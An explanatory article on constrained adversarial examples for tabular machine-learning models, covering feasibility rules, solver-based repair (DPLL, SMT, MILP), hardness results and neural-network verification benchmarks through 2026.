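# Adversarial examples under logical constraints: how rule-abiding inputs are generated and repaired

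## What it means for an altered input to obey the rules

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model misjudges it. Researchers first studied the effect in images, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a model mislabel the image. Models that work on tables have the same weakness, including those that score loan applications, flag fraudulent payments or detect hostile network traffic, but there is less research on them. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) conducted what they describe as the first systematic review of the subject and found 53 studies that introduce or apply such attacks.

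The input to a tabular model is a feature vector, a list of numbers and categories that a program computes from a real object such as a loan or a web page. For a web page, these might include the length of its address and the share of its links that are broken. The set of possible vectors is the feature space, and the set of real objects is the problem space. Many possible vectors don't correspond to any real object. A vector computed from a real object obeys certain rules because the object exists, but an algorithm that changes the vector's values may break them. This is mostly not an issue for images, because a grid of slightly changed pixels is still an image.

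In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a network intrusion detector on 1,000 traffic records with HopSkipJumpAttack, a method designed for images. One feature, the state of the connection, was in one-hot form: each possible state had its own column, with a 1 in the column that applied and 0 in all the others. The attack filled those columns with values as high as 247,739. By the usual count, it changed the model's verdict on 81.8% of the records, but only 0.12% remained after Silva and colleagues discounted that figure for distance from the originals and for broken encodings. The 0.12% mostly reflects the attack's failure to test the model, not the model's robustness. When they forced the output of the same attack back into valid codes, it still changed 42.9% of the verdicts.

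### Distance limits and the gradient step

Any attack needs a limit on how much it may change the input. Without one, an attacker could swap a bankrupt applicant's record for a millionaire's, and the model's changed prediction would be correct. If x is the original vector and δ is the change, the altered vector is x + δ. Three measures of the size of δ are common. The ℓ0 distance is the number of features that changed. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any feature. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), these distances are 2, 0.5 and 0.4.

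In an image, a small distance usually means that a person sees the same picture, but a small change to a table row can alter its meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The ℓ0 distance is 1, the smallest possible change, yet the application now describes a much riskier borrower. Researchers disagree about which measure suits tables best. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) argue that distances across columns with different units and meanings have no sensible interpretation, so they favour ℓ0. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) use ℓ2 because it can handle numbers and categories together. However, switching a one-hot feature from one category to another changes two columns by 1 each, which is an ℓ2 distance of √2,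 or about 1.41. Unless the columns have been rescaled, any limit below that rules out every change of category while still allowing numerical features to change.

The standard way of searching within a limit is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It works with the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss shows, for each feature, whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it. One step of PGD is

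xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the vector after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. The projection Π then takes the whole updated point and, if it has left the permitted region around x, moves it to the nearest point inside.

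Suppose an attack starts at x = (0.50, 0.20) with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.10 and a step of 0.04, and the gradient stays positive for the first feature and negative for the second. Two steps lead to (0.58, 0.12). A third would lead to (0.62, 0.08), which exceeds the limit, so the projection clips it to (0.60, 0.10). This result is reasonable if the features are pixels, but a value of 0.10 has no meaning if the second feature records whether a page contains a certain function.

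### The problem with the rules added

Let M be the model and Ω the set of rules, and write x + δ ⊨ Ω when the altered vector satisfies every rule in the set. The constrained problem is to find a change δ such that

- M(x + δ) ≠ y, so the model errs;
- x + δ ⊨ Ω, so the altered vector is compliant;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the limit ε under the chosen distance.

A vector is violating if it breaks at least one rule. Versions of the problem share the same structure but differ in detail. Sheatsley and colleagues look for the smallest δ that meets the conditions, while *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distance with a cost and a budget. Making no change satisfies the second and third conditions, because the original came from a real object, but fails the first whenever the model was already correct. The attack has to move from one point where all the rules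 hold to another where they hold and the model is wrong, and many of the points in between may be violating. PGD's projection enforces the distance limit, which for ℓ∞ only requires clipping each feature separately, but it does not enforce Ω.

The second condition, that the altered input obey the rules, matters for two reasons. First, a system may block inputs that break the rules. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes one in which a monitor checks each input, quarantines any that violate the rules and sends back a rejection. A violating input achieves nothing against such a system, even if it would have fooled the model. Second, a test that counts impossible records as successful attacks measures performance on inputs the model will never receive. Two widely used scores include the condition. The feasible success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the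 result is both misclassified and compliant. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy under attack, with every violating result counted as a failed attack.

An altered input can obey the rules and still be useless to an attacker, because a vector can satisfy every rule in Ω and describe a harmless flow. A hostile network flow must still do harm after the alteration, and a phishing page must still resemble the site it imitates. Sheatsley and colleagues treat these as separate requirements in addition to the rules.

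### Four kinds of rule

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) classify the rules into four kinds in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. Their dataset of loans from Lending Club, an American lending company, has real examples of most kinds.

Some rules make features immutable. In the loan data, the lender controls 19 features, so an applicant cannot change them. Other rules set bounds. Simonetto and colleagues limited each feature to the range between its lowest and highest values in the training data, which gives 94 conditions for 47 features. A third kind of rule fixes a feature's type. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' work on phishing pages, for example, one feature records whether a page uses the "mailto" function, which opens an email. Its value must be 0 or 1, so an altered vector with 0.5 in that place does not correspond to any possible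 page. The one-hot format is also a rule of this kind.

The fourth kind ties features together. In the loan data, the monthly instalment I depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attack raises the amount by 1% and leaves the other three values unchanged, each value is still plausible by itself, but the instalment should now be 335.46, so no lender's records would contain this loan. An equation like the one linking these four values holds only on a surface in the feature space, and almost any change that ignores the equation moves the input off that surface.

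Bounds and types are structure constraints: each concerns one feature alone, including the way a program encodes it. Rules of the fourth kind are relation constraints. Immutability also concerns one feature at a time, but it compares the altered value with the original one, so nobody can check it by looking at the altered vector in isolation. The same goes for a rule in the botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues used in the 2021 study, under which an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections. (A botnet is a network of hijacked computers.)

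The first three kinds are fairly easy to enforce. An attack can leave immutable features out of its updates, clip numbers to their bounds, round features that must be whole numbers, and keep only the largest column of a one-hot group. Relation constraints cause most of the difficulty, and they appear in every field studied so far. The host name in a web address cannot be longer than the address. A packet sent over the common internet protocols should not exceed 1,500 bytes. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, lists arithmetic relations between loan fields, along with requirements that transaction amounts be positive and one-hot codes be valid.

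The number of such rules varies widely between datasets and is a poor measure of how hard they are to satisfy. Among the five datasets in *TabularBench*, the botnet data have 360 rules over 756 features, while a malware dataset has 7 rules over 24,222 features. Yet Simonetto and colleagues call the malware data the most challenging of the five to attack, because each rule involves most of the features. One of the malware rules links many yes-or-no columns, each marking a function that the program imports, to a single column with the total number of imports.

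Many relations have an if-then form. In the data on web addresses, for example, if an address contains "http", it must also contain a slash. "If A then B" is equivalent to "A is false or B is true", and writing the rules in this second form lets logical solvers process them.

### Protocol and service

An example from Sheatsley and colleagues is small enough to work through in full. A network record has two features. The protocol, the method by which the data travel, is TCP or UDP. The service is SSH (remote login), DNS (looking up internet addresses) or NTP (setting clocks). SSH works only with TCP, NTP only with UDP, and DNS with either. Of the six conceivable pairs, four are valid:

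- TCP with SSH
- TCP with DNS
- UDP with DNS
- UDP with NTP

The rules fit into two conditions, both of which must hold:

(protocol is TCP, or service is DNS or NTP) and (protocol is UDP, or service is SSH or DNS)

This is conjunctive normal form, or CNF. The elementary conditions, such as "protocol is TCP", are literals. Literals joined by "or" make a clause, and clauses joined by "and" make the formula. A record complies when at least one literal in every clause is true. A record with UDP and SSH violates the first clause because the protocol is not TCP and the service is neither DNS nor NTP. A record with TCP and NTP violates the second.

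Suppose an attack has produced a record that pairs UDP with SSH, which violates the rules. Repair means making this record comply, and any one of three changes is enough: setting the protocol to TCP, the service to DNS, or the service to NTP. All three results are at an ℓ0 distance of 1 from the violating record and satisfy the rules equally well, but they can affect the attack differently. If the original record was TCP with SSH and the attack changed the protocol to UDP, the first repair restores the original, which the model classified correctly, so the attack fails.

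A third feature makes repair harder. TCP packets carry flags, which manage a connection, and UDP packets do not. Suppose the new feature is the record's flag, with the value SYN, ACK or none, and a new rule allows SYN and ACK only with TCP. The record TCP, NTP, SYN breaks the rule about NTP. Changing the protocol to UDP fixes that but breaks the flag rule, because a UDP record now carries a TCP flag. Clearing the flag would complete the repair in two changes, whereas changing the service to SSH or DNS would have needed only one. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that repair is not trivial because fixing one feature can make others break the rules.

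### Searching for a repair with DPLL

A person can see the answer when there are three features, but with hundreds, a SAT solver is needed. This is a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The basic procedure, DPLL, dates from the early 1960s and is named after its inventors, Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. Sheatsley and colleagues adapt it for repair.

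DPLL works on statements that are either true or false. Let "TCP" stand for "the protocol is TCP", so that its being false means UDP, and treat the services and flags in the same way. The example then has these clauses:

1. not SSH, or TCP
2. not NTP, or not TCP
3. SSH, or DNS, or NTP
4. not SSH, or not DNS
5. not SSH, or not NTP
6. not DNS, or not NTP
7. not SYN, or TCP
8. not ACK, or TCP
9. not SYN, or not ACK

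Clauses 3 to 6 ensure that a record has exactly one service, and clause 9 that it has at most one flag. Suppose further that the search may change any of the three features but must leave the record with some flag. That adds one more clause:

10. SYN, or ACK

The altered record is again TCP, NTP, SYN. DPLL first looks for clauses with a single literal, since those leave no choice. There are none, so it picks a statement and tries a value. Suppose it keeps the altered record's service by setting NTP to true.

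DPLL then works out which other values the trial value forces, a step known as unit propagation. Clause 2 forces TCP to be false, and clauses 5 and 6 force SSH and DNS to be false. With TCP false, clauses 7 and 8 force SYN and ACK to be false. Clause 10 then has no literal left that could be true, which is a conflict. DPLL backtracks by undoing the trial value and everything that followed from it, then sets NTP to false.

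This satisfies clauses 2, 5 and 6. TCP is never negated in the remaining clauses, so DPLL sets it to true, which cannot make any of them false (a step called pure literal elimination). DPLL must still choose between SSH and DNS and between SYN and ACK. If it tries SSH and then SYN, propagation makes DNS and ACK false, and every clause holds. The search ends with TCP, SSH and SYN true and one feature changed.

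The search could equally have ended with DNS, or with ACK in place of SYN, which would have meant a second, unnecessary change. Plain DPLL stops at the first combination that satisfies the clauses. It doesn't measure distance or check the model's classification, so keeping the repair small and still misclassified requires separate steps.

A repair can restrict the freed features, which are the ones the solver may change while the others stay fixed. If the restriction is too tight, there can be no valid repair. For example, if the service has to stay NTP and clause 10 still applies, propagation reaches the same conflict before DPLL has tried any value, which proves that no repair exists. Freeing too many features can make the search take too long, because the number of combinations doubles with every added statement.

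Instalments and packet sizes are awkward to express as yes-or-no statements. An SMT solver, such as the Z3 solver that Ben-Tov and colleagues use for repair, extends the search to literals that are statements of arithmetic, such as "host name length ≤ address length". It checks that some set of numbers can make all the chosen literals true together. A solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It searches for the best solution by a stated measure, such as the compliant vector nearest to the altered one.

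### Sound and complete rule sets

A solver can guarantee that a vector satisfies the rule set Ω, but whether the vector could really occur depends on how good Ω is. A rule set is sound if every vector that satisfies it could really occur, and complete if every vector that could really occur satisfies it.

Either one is easy to achieve alone. A set with no rules accepts everything, so it cannot turn away a real record, and it is complete. A set that contradicts itself accepts nothing, so it never lets an impossible record through, and it is sound. Both are useless. The two-feature example also shows the cases in between, if the four pairs listed earlier are taken as the truth:

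| Rule set | Pairs accepted | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | all 6 | no | yes |
| "SSH only with TCP" alone | 5, including TCP with NTP | no | yes |
| Both rules | the 4 valid pairs | yes | yes |
| Both rules, plus "never NTP" | 3 | yes | no |
| "Protocol is TCP" and "protocol is UDP" | none | yes | no |

An unsound rule set can let impossible records count as successful attacks in a robustness test, which makes the model look weaker than it is. If the rule set is incomplete, the test rejects attacks that could really happen, and the model looks stronger than it is. The second error is probably more dangerous for anyone who has to rely on the model, because it hides a real weakness.

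Outside a toy example, nobody can check soundness or completeness exactly, because that would require a full list of possible records. In an appendix, Sheatsley and colleagues describe NTP as a service that can run over both TCP and UDP. If so, TCP with NTP is a real pair, and the toy example's set of four pairs is sound but incomplete. The bounds in the loan data may also exclude possible records, as may any rules learned from a sample. A loan larger than every loan in the training data would break the bounds, even though a lender could grant it.

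## Exact solvers and the limits on them, 2016 onward

A solver can search directly for an adversarial example that obeys the rules, rather than altering a vector first and repairing it afterwards. The analyst gives the solver three conditions: the model errs, the rules hold, and the change stays within its limit. The solver can then either return a vector that meets all three or prove that none exists, which means the model is robust at that point for that limit and set of rules. PGD cannot prove this, because it can miss an adversarial example that exists.

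To use an exact solver, the analyst has to write the model itself in the solver's language. The right language depends on the kind of model.

### Neural networks as linear constraints

Most of a neural network is already linear, so a MILP solver can take it almost as it stands. Each unit takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. The most common choice is ReLU, a = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Only the bend at zero needs special treatment. The usual encoding adds a binary variable p for the unit, together with a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0 on the values that z can take within the distance limit:

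- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u · p
- a ≤ z − l · (1 − p)

When p is 1, the last line becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z makes a equal to z. When p is 0, a ≤ u · p becomes a ≤ 0, so a is zero, and a ≥ z keeps z from being positive.

The bounds on z are computed from the bounds on the inputs, layer by layer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use them to sort the units into three groups. Units whose lower bound is at least zero are always on (a = z), and units whose upper bound is at most zero are always off (a = 0), so neither group needs binary variables. Each remaining unit is undecided and can double the number of cases in the search, so tight bounds save a lot of computation.

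A toy phishing detector shows how to add a rule to the solver's problem. Let h be the length of a page's host name and w the length of its whole address, both in hundreds of characters. The detector has one hidden unit with input z = h − w and output a = max(0, z), and it calls the page safe if a is at least 0.05. A phishing page with h = 0.4 and w = 0.5 gives a = 0, so the detector correctly flags it. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets h range from 0.3 to 0.5 and w from 0.4 to 0.6, so z ranges from −0.3 to 0.1 and the unit is undecided.

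Without rules, the solver can choose h = 0.5 and w = 0.4. Then a is 0.1 and the detector calls the page safe, but a 50-character host name cannot fit inside a 40-character address. Suppose the rule h ≤ w is added. The detector calls the page safe only if a ≥ 0.05, and since a ≤ 0.1 · p, p must be 1. Then a equals z, so h must exceed w by at least 0.05, which contradicts the rule. The solver has proved that no compliant attack on the same model exists within the limit.

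Most other rules are just as easy to add. An immutable feature becomes an equation, and a one-hot group becomes binary columns that sum to 1. A clause also becomes an inequality, because at least one of its literals must be true. For example, "protocol is TCP, or service is DNS or NTP" becomes TCP + DNS + NTP ≥ 1. A negated literal such as "not SSH" is written as 1 − SSH. The instalment formula for loans is harder to add because it isn't linear when all four values can change. If the interest rate is fixed at 1% a month and the term at 36 months, the formula reduces to I = 0.033214 · L, which a MILP solver accepts.

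### Sums of decision trees

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as "is A below 2?", until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees, and the sign of the total gives the predicted class. The output changes in jumps, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015; abridged conference version, 2016) showed how to write such a model as a MILP and find the nearest input that it misclassifies.

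They illustrate the encoding with a single tree over two features, here called A and B. The thresholds below follow from their distance formula.

- If A < 1, the output is −2.
- If A is at least 1 but below 2, the output is +1.
- If A ≥ 2 and B < 1, the output is −1.
- If A ≥ 2 and B ≥ 1, the output is +2.

The original input is A = 0, B = 3, with output −2. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be binary variables for the tests A < 2, A < 1 and B < 1, and let l₁ to l₄ mark which of the four leaves, in the order of the list, is active. To find the nearest input with a non-negative output, the solver minimises the squared ℓ2 distance

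4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂

under these constraints:

- p₁ ≤ p₀
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1
- l₁ + l₂ = p₀
- l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂
- l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0

The constraint p₁ ≤ p₀ keeps the tests consistent, since any A below 1 is also below 2. The next four lines make only the leaf that the tests lead to active, and the last line forces the verdict to change. The output is constant between adjacent thresholds, so the best value of a feature is either its original value or the nearest edge of another interval. The distance therefore depends only on the tests. The solution here is to raise A to 1, at a distance of 1.

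Suppose next that real records never have a value of A that is at least 1 but less than 2. The equation p₀ = p₁ expresses this rule. No compliant input can reach the leaf with +1, so the nearest compliant attack is now A = 2, B = 3, at a distance of 2. If A is immutable instead, p₀ and p₁ are both 1, so l₁ must be 1 and the output must be −2. No values satisfy the last constraint, and the solver reports that there is no attack.

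Kantchelian and colleagues give a similar example for K binary features of which exactly one must be 1. If pᵢ stands for the test "feature i is below 0.5", the rule is p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1. A rule such as h ≤ w takes more work, because the test variables record only the interval that contains each feature. The analyst has to add the values of h and w as further variables and constrain them to agree with the tests.

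The experiment used no such rules. Kantchelian and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in 784-pixel images, which they chose partly because pixels can vary independently. For each of 100 test images that every model classified correctly, a commercial solver found the smallest change that fooled a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, and the smallest that fooled a random forest of 80. These two models were the easiest to fool of the seven compared, under every distance tried, although they were among the most accurate. The experiment is good evidence that exact search can handle tree ensembles of a practical size, but it doesn't show how domain rules affect the running time.

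### Splitting cases only when necessary

Giving every undecided ReLU unit its own binary variable can be wasteful, since many of the choices may not affect the answer. Katz and colleagues used this observation to build Reluplex, an SMT solver, in 2017. It treats each unit's input z and output a as separate variables and first solves only the linear part of the problem. It then corrects pairs that violate a = max(0, z), and splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only when necessary. Once every unit in a case is settled, that case is an ordinary linear program.

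Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex could take a few hours to check one data point on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden units. A general-purpose SMT solver does worse. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) used the solver Z3 to check whether an attacker who picks at random among several attacks could achieve a given error rate against every neural network in a set. The encoding gives either such an attack or a proof that there is none, but Z3 could solve only small examples, and a MILP version scaled better.

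Some later tools use the logical search more fully. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, treats the state of each unit as a literal, much as DPLL treats "the protocol is TCP". When the tool finds that a combination of states is impossible, it adds a clause that excludes it, so the search does not repeat the conflict.

### Binarized networks as clauses

If the weights and activations of a network are all +1 or −1, a plain SAT solver is enough. Narodytska and colleagues described such an encoding for these binarized networks in 2018. Take a unit with three inputs and weights +1, +1 and −1, whose output is +1 when the weighted sum is positive. Let A, B and C be the statements that each input is +1. An input adds 1 to the sum when its sign matches its weight and subtracts 1 otherwise, so the output is +1 exactly when at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" are true. If O stands for "the output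 is +1", six clauses express this:

- not O, or A, or B
- not O, or A, or not C
- not O, or B, or not C
- O, or not A, or not B
- O, or not A, or C
- O, or not B, or C

Larger units also compare the number of matches with a threshold, but the combinations soon become too numerous to list. The condition "at least 50 of these 100 literals are true" would take about 10²⁹ clauses if listed this way. Adding statements that keep a running count of the matches makes the formula a manageable size. The same kind of counter can express a limit on the number of changed features.

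Rules in CNF then need no translation. The rule "SSH only with TCP" is the clause "not SSH, or TCP", and it goes into the same formula as the clauses for the network. The solver handles conflicts from the network and from the rules in the same way.

### Satisfying the rules

Such queries can take too long for three separate reasons, and stating them precisely requires a few definitions. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. The hardest of these are NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and few researchers expect one to exist. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

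Deciding whether any values satisfy an arbitrary set of clauses is NP-complete, even if each clause has at most three literals (3-SAT). The rules alone can therefore make a query hard, even without considering the model.

Repair can be as hard as 3-SAT when some features are fixed, even if the attack starts from a real record that already obeys the rules. Suppose a new literal s is added to every clause in a set. Every vector with s true is then compliant, so compliant starting points are easy to find. But if an attack sets s to false and the repair may not change it back, the repair must satisfy the original clauses, which can be as hard as any 3-SAT problem.

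### Finding the smallest repair

Real rules are often easy to satisfy, but the smallest repair can still be hard to find, as the vertex cover problem shows. A graph is a set of points with edges that join some pairs of them, and a vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

Vertex cover can be turned into a repair problem with one binary feature for each point and one rule "u or v" for each edge between points u and v. These rules are easy to satisfy, since setting every feature to 1 is enough. The vector in which every feature is 0 violates all of them. Repairing it requires changing at least one feature in each rule, so the changed features form a vertex cover, and changing the features in any vertex cover gives a valid repair. The smallest repair by ℓ0 distance therefore corresponds to the smallest vertex cover. A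 fast method that always found this repair would also solve vertex cover quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

Take five features joined in a path, a–b–c–d–e. The rules are

(a or b) and (b or c) and (c or d) and (d or e)

Changing b and d satisfies all four. One change cannot be enough, because the rules "a or b" and "d or e" have no feature in common. A naive repair might go through the rules in order and, wherever one fails, set its first feature to 1:

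1. "a or b" fails, so the repair sets a.
2. "b or c" still fails, so it sets b.
3. "c or d" fails, so it sets c.
4. "d or e" fails, so it sets d.

It makes four changes when two would be enough. Setting the second feature each time would have changed only b and d, but only by luck. Suppose instead that 100 rules have the form "u₁ or s", "u₂ or s" and so on, with the same s in all of them. Setting the first feature each time makes 100 changes, although setting s alone would satisfy them all.

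A method that sets both features in each violated rule is more reliable. It also makes four changes on the path, but it never makes more than twice as many as necessary, because the rules it acts on share no features and any repair must change at least one feature in each. This guarantee no longer holds when rules can have many literals. The same construction then gives the set cover problem. Unless P = NP, no fast method for that problem can guarantee a result much better than ln n times the optimum, where n is the number of rules.

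Mutual exclusions ("not both u and v") are common in real data, and they cause the same difficulty if the repair starts with every feature at 1. An oversized repair still yields a compliant vector, but its extra changes can push the vector past the distance limit or undo the misclassification. The attack then counts as a failure in a robustness test, although it would have succeeded with a smaller repair.

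### Fooling the model

The query can be hard because of the model alone, even with no rules and no distance limit. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this for tree ensembles by turning any 3-SAT formula into an ensemble. Each feature stands for one variable, with values above 0.5 meaning "true". Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its variables one after another, and exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. If the formula has 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path holds −13, and all the other leaves hold +1.

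The tree for the clause "x₀, or not x₁, or x₂" outputs −13 only when x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false. An input that satisfies every clause gets +1 from each of the 13 trees, for a total of 13. An input that makes any clause false gets at most −13 + 12 = −1. The ensemble's output is therefore positive only for inputs that satisfy the formula, so a fast way to find such an input would solve 3-SAT quickly.

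This result concerns finding an input with the other verdict at any distance from a given record. For a trained model that is easy, because the training data usually contain plenty of such inputs. The hard part of an ordinary attack is finding one near the record. The hardness result also extends to attacks with a distance limit, because the limit can be wide enough to include every true-or-false combination in the construction.

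Katz and colleagues proved the corresponding result for ReLU networks. As Gross and colleagues restate it, given a range for each input and each output, it is NP-hard to decide whether some input within the input ranges produces outputs within the output ranges. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester encoded 3-SAT formulas as test networks with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses gives a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs.

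One network of this size has a unit for each clause. The clause "x₀, or not x₁, or x₂" becomes the unit max(0, x₁ − x₀ − x₂). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The remaining 2v units are used to rule out inputs such as 0.5. For each input x, the expression max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these expressions, and the query requires it to be at most 0. This trick is useful beyond the hardness proof because it turns a rule about the inputs, here that they must be binary, into a condition on the network's output.

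Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the problem easier. Weng and colleagues studied the smallest ℓ1 change that fools a ReLU network with n units. They proved, by reduction from the set cover problem, that unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true value, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growth with n and doesn't give the error for any particular network.

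### Cases that stay easy

If the rules are linear inequalities over real numbers, fast methods can find the nearest compliant point, even with many features. The problem is a linear program for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances and a convex quadratic program for ℓ2. The permitted region is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two compliant points is also compliant, so a search that keeps reducing the distance cannot get stuck far from the best point.

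The ℓ0 distance, which Sheatsley and colleagues favour for tabular data, is an exception. If each rule "u or v" in the vertex cover example becomes u + v ≥ 1, and the features can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, each rule still requires at least one nonzero feature. Changing as few features as possible is therefore as hard as before.

Finding the nearest valid point under the other distances also stops being easy when features must be whole numbers. Suppose three features start at zero and must satisfy u + v ≥ 1, v + w ≥ 1 and u + w ≥ 1. Over real numbers, the nearest valid point by ℓ1 distance is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 1.5. If the features must be 0 or 1, the best repair sets two of them to 1, at a distance of 2. Rounding every 0.5 up changes all three features, one more than needed, and rounding every 0.5 down leaves all three rules broken. A solver can try every combination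 of three features, but there are too many combinations to try with hundreds.

An "or" between inequalities has the same effect. For a number between 0 and 1, the rule "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1" allows only 0 and 1, so an "or" can restrict a variable to whole numbers. With k rules of this kind, the permitted region can split into 2ᵏ separate pieces. Finding the nearest point in any one piece is easy, but there may be too many pieces to check.

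Repair remains easy under some rules on whole numbers. If every rule only bounds a feature or compares two of them, as "host name length ≤ address length" does, a linear program for the ℓ1 distance has a whole-number solution even without an integer constraint. Clauses with at most two literals are easy to satisfy, but finding the smallest repair can still be hard, as in the vertex cover example. One-hot groups that share no features with other rules are also simple, because a solver can treat each group separately.

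Linear models and single decision trees are also easy to include. With linear rules over real numbers and a distance other than ℓ0, fooling a linear model requires solving one linear program, and fooling a single decision tree requires solving at most one convex program for each leaf that gives a wrong prediction. Summing many trees makes the problem hard because the solver must find a combination of leaves that a single input can reach.

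### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Most leading verifiers for neural networks now combine fast bounds with branching. For an undecided ReLU unit, Weng and colleagues replace the bend with two straight lines:

(u / (u − l)) · z ≤ a ≤ (u / (u − l)) · (z − l)

Carrying such lines through the network gives a range for the output. If every value in that range gives the correct verdict, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem by fixing the state of a unit or dividing the range of an input, then tries again on each part.

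In the toy phishing detector, l is −0.3 and u is 0.1, so the upper line is a ≤ 0.25 · (z + 0.3). The rule h ≤ w means that z is at most 0, where the line allows a to be as high as 0.075. This is above the threshold of 0.05, so the verifier cannot complete the proof. But if it also uses the rule to lower u to 0, the unit is always off, so a is 0 and the proof succeeds. A rule is most useful to such a verifier when it tightens the bounds inside the network.

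*Fit-LRP* (2026) describes Clip-and-Verify, a method in the most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN. Clip-and-Verify computes exact bounds when a single linear inequality cuts into the box of permitted inputs. It handles several inequalities one at a time, which is fast but lets in some inputs that the rules forbid. Proofs remain valid, because anything true of every input in the larger region is also true of those in the smaller one, but some true results become harder to prove. Clip-and-Verify cut the number of subproblems by up to 96% in its developers' experiments. It cannot clip to regions that an "or" has split up. *Fit-LRP* attempts to handle several inequalities exactly and to cover regions that are not convex.

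An annual competition measures what the tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools run on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, was close behind with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks. Some time limits are averages over the benchmark.

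| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Queries | Proofs | Attacks | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| 3-SAT formulas as networks | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 s | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100 s | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
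| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden units each. When their developers first checked them, a query took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries within the limit of about two minutes per query.

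A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query on VGG16, the largest network, though some of those queries allow only one pixel to change. On transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, it left 77 of 200 queries unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. No tool proved any case for the binarized networks, though three found attacks. These results are therefore evidence of how vulnerable the binarized networks are, but not of whether verifiers can prove networks of this size robust.

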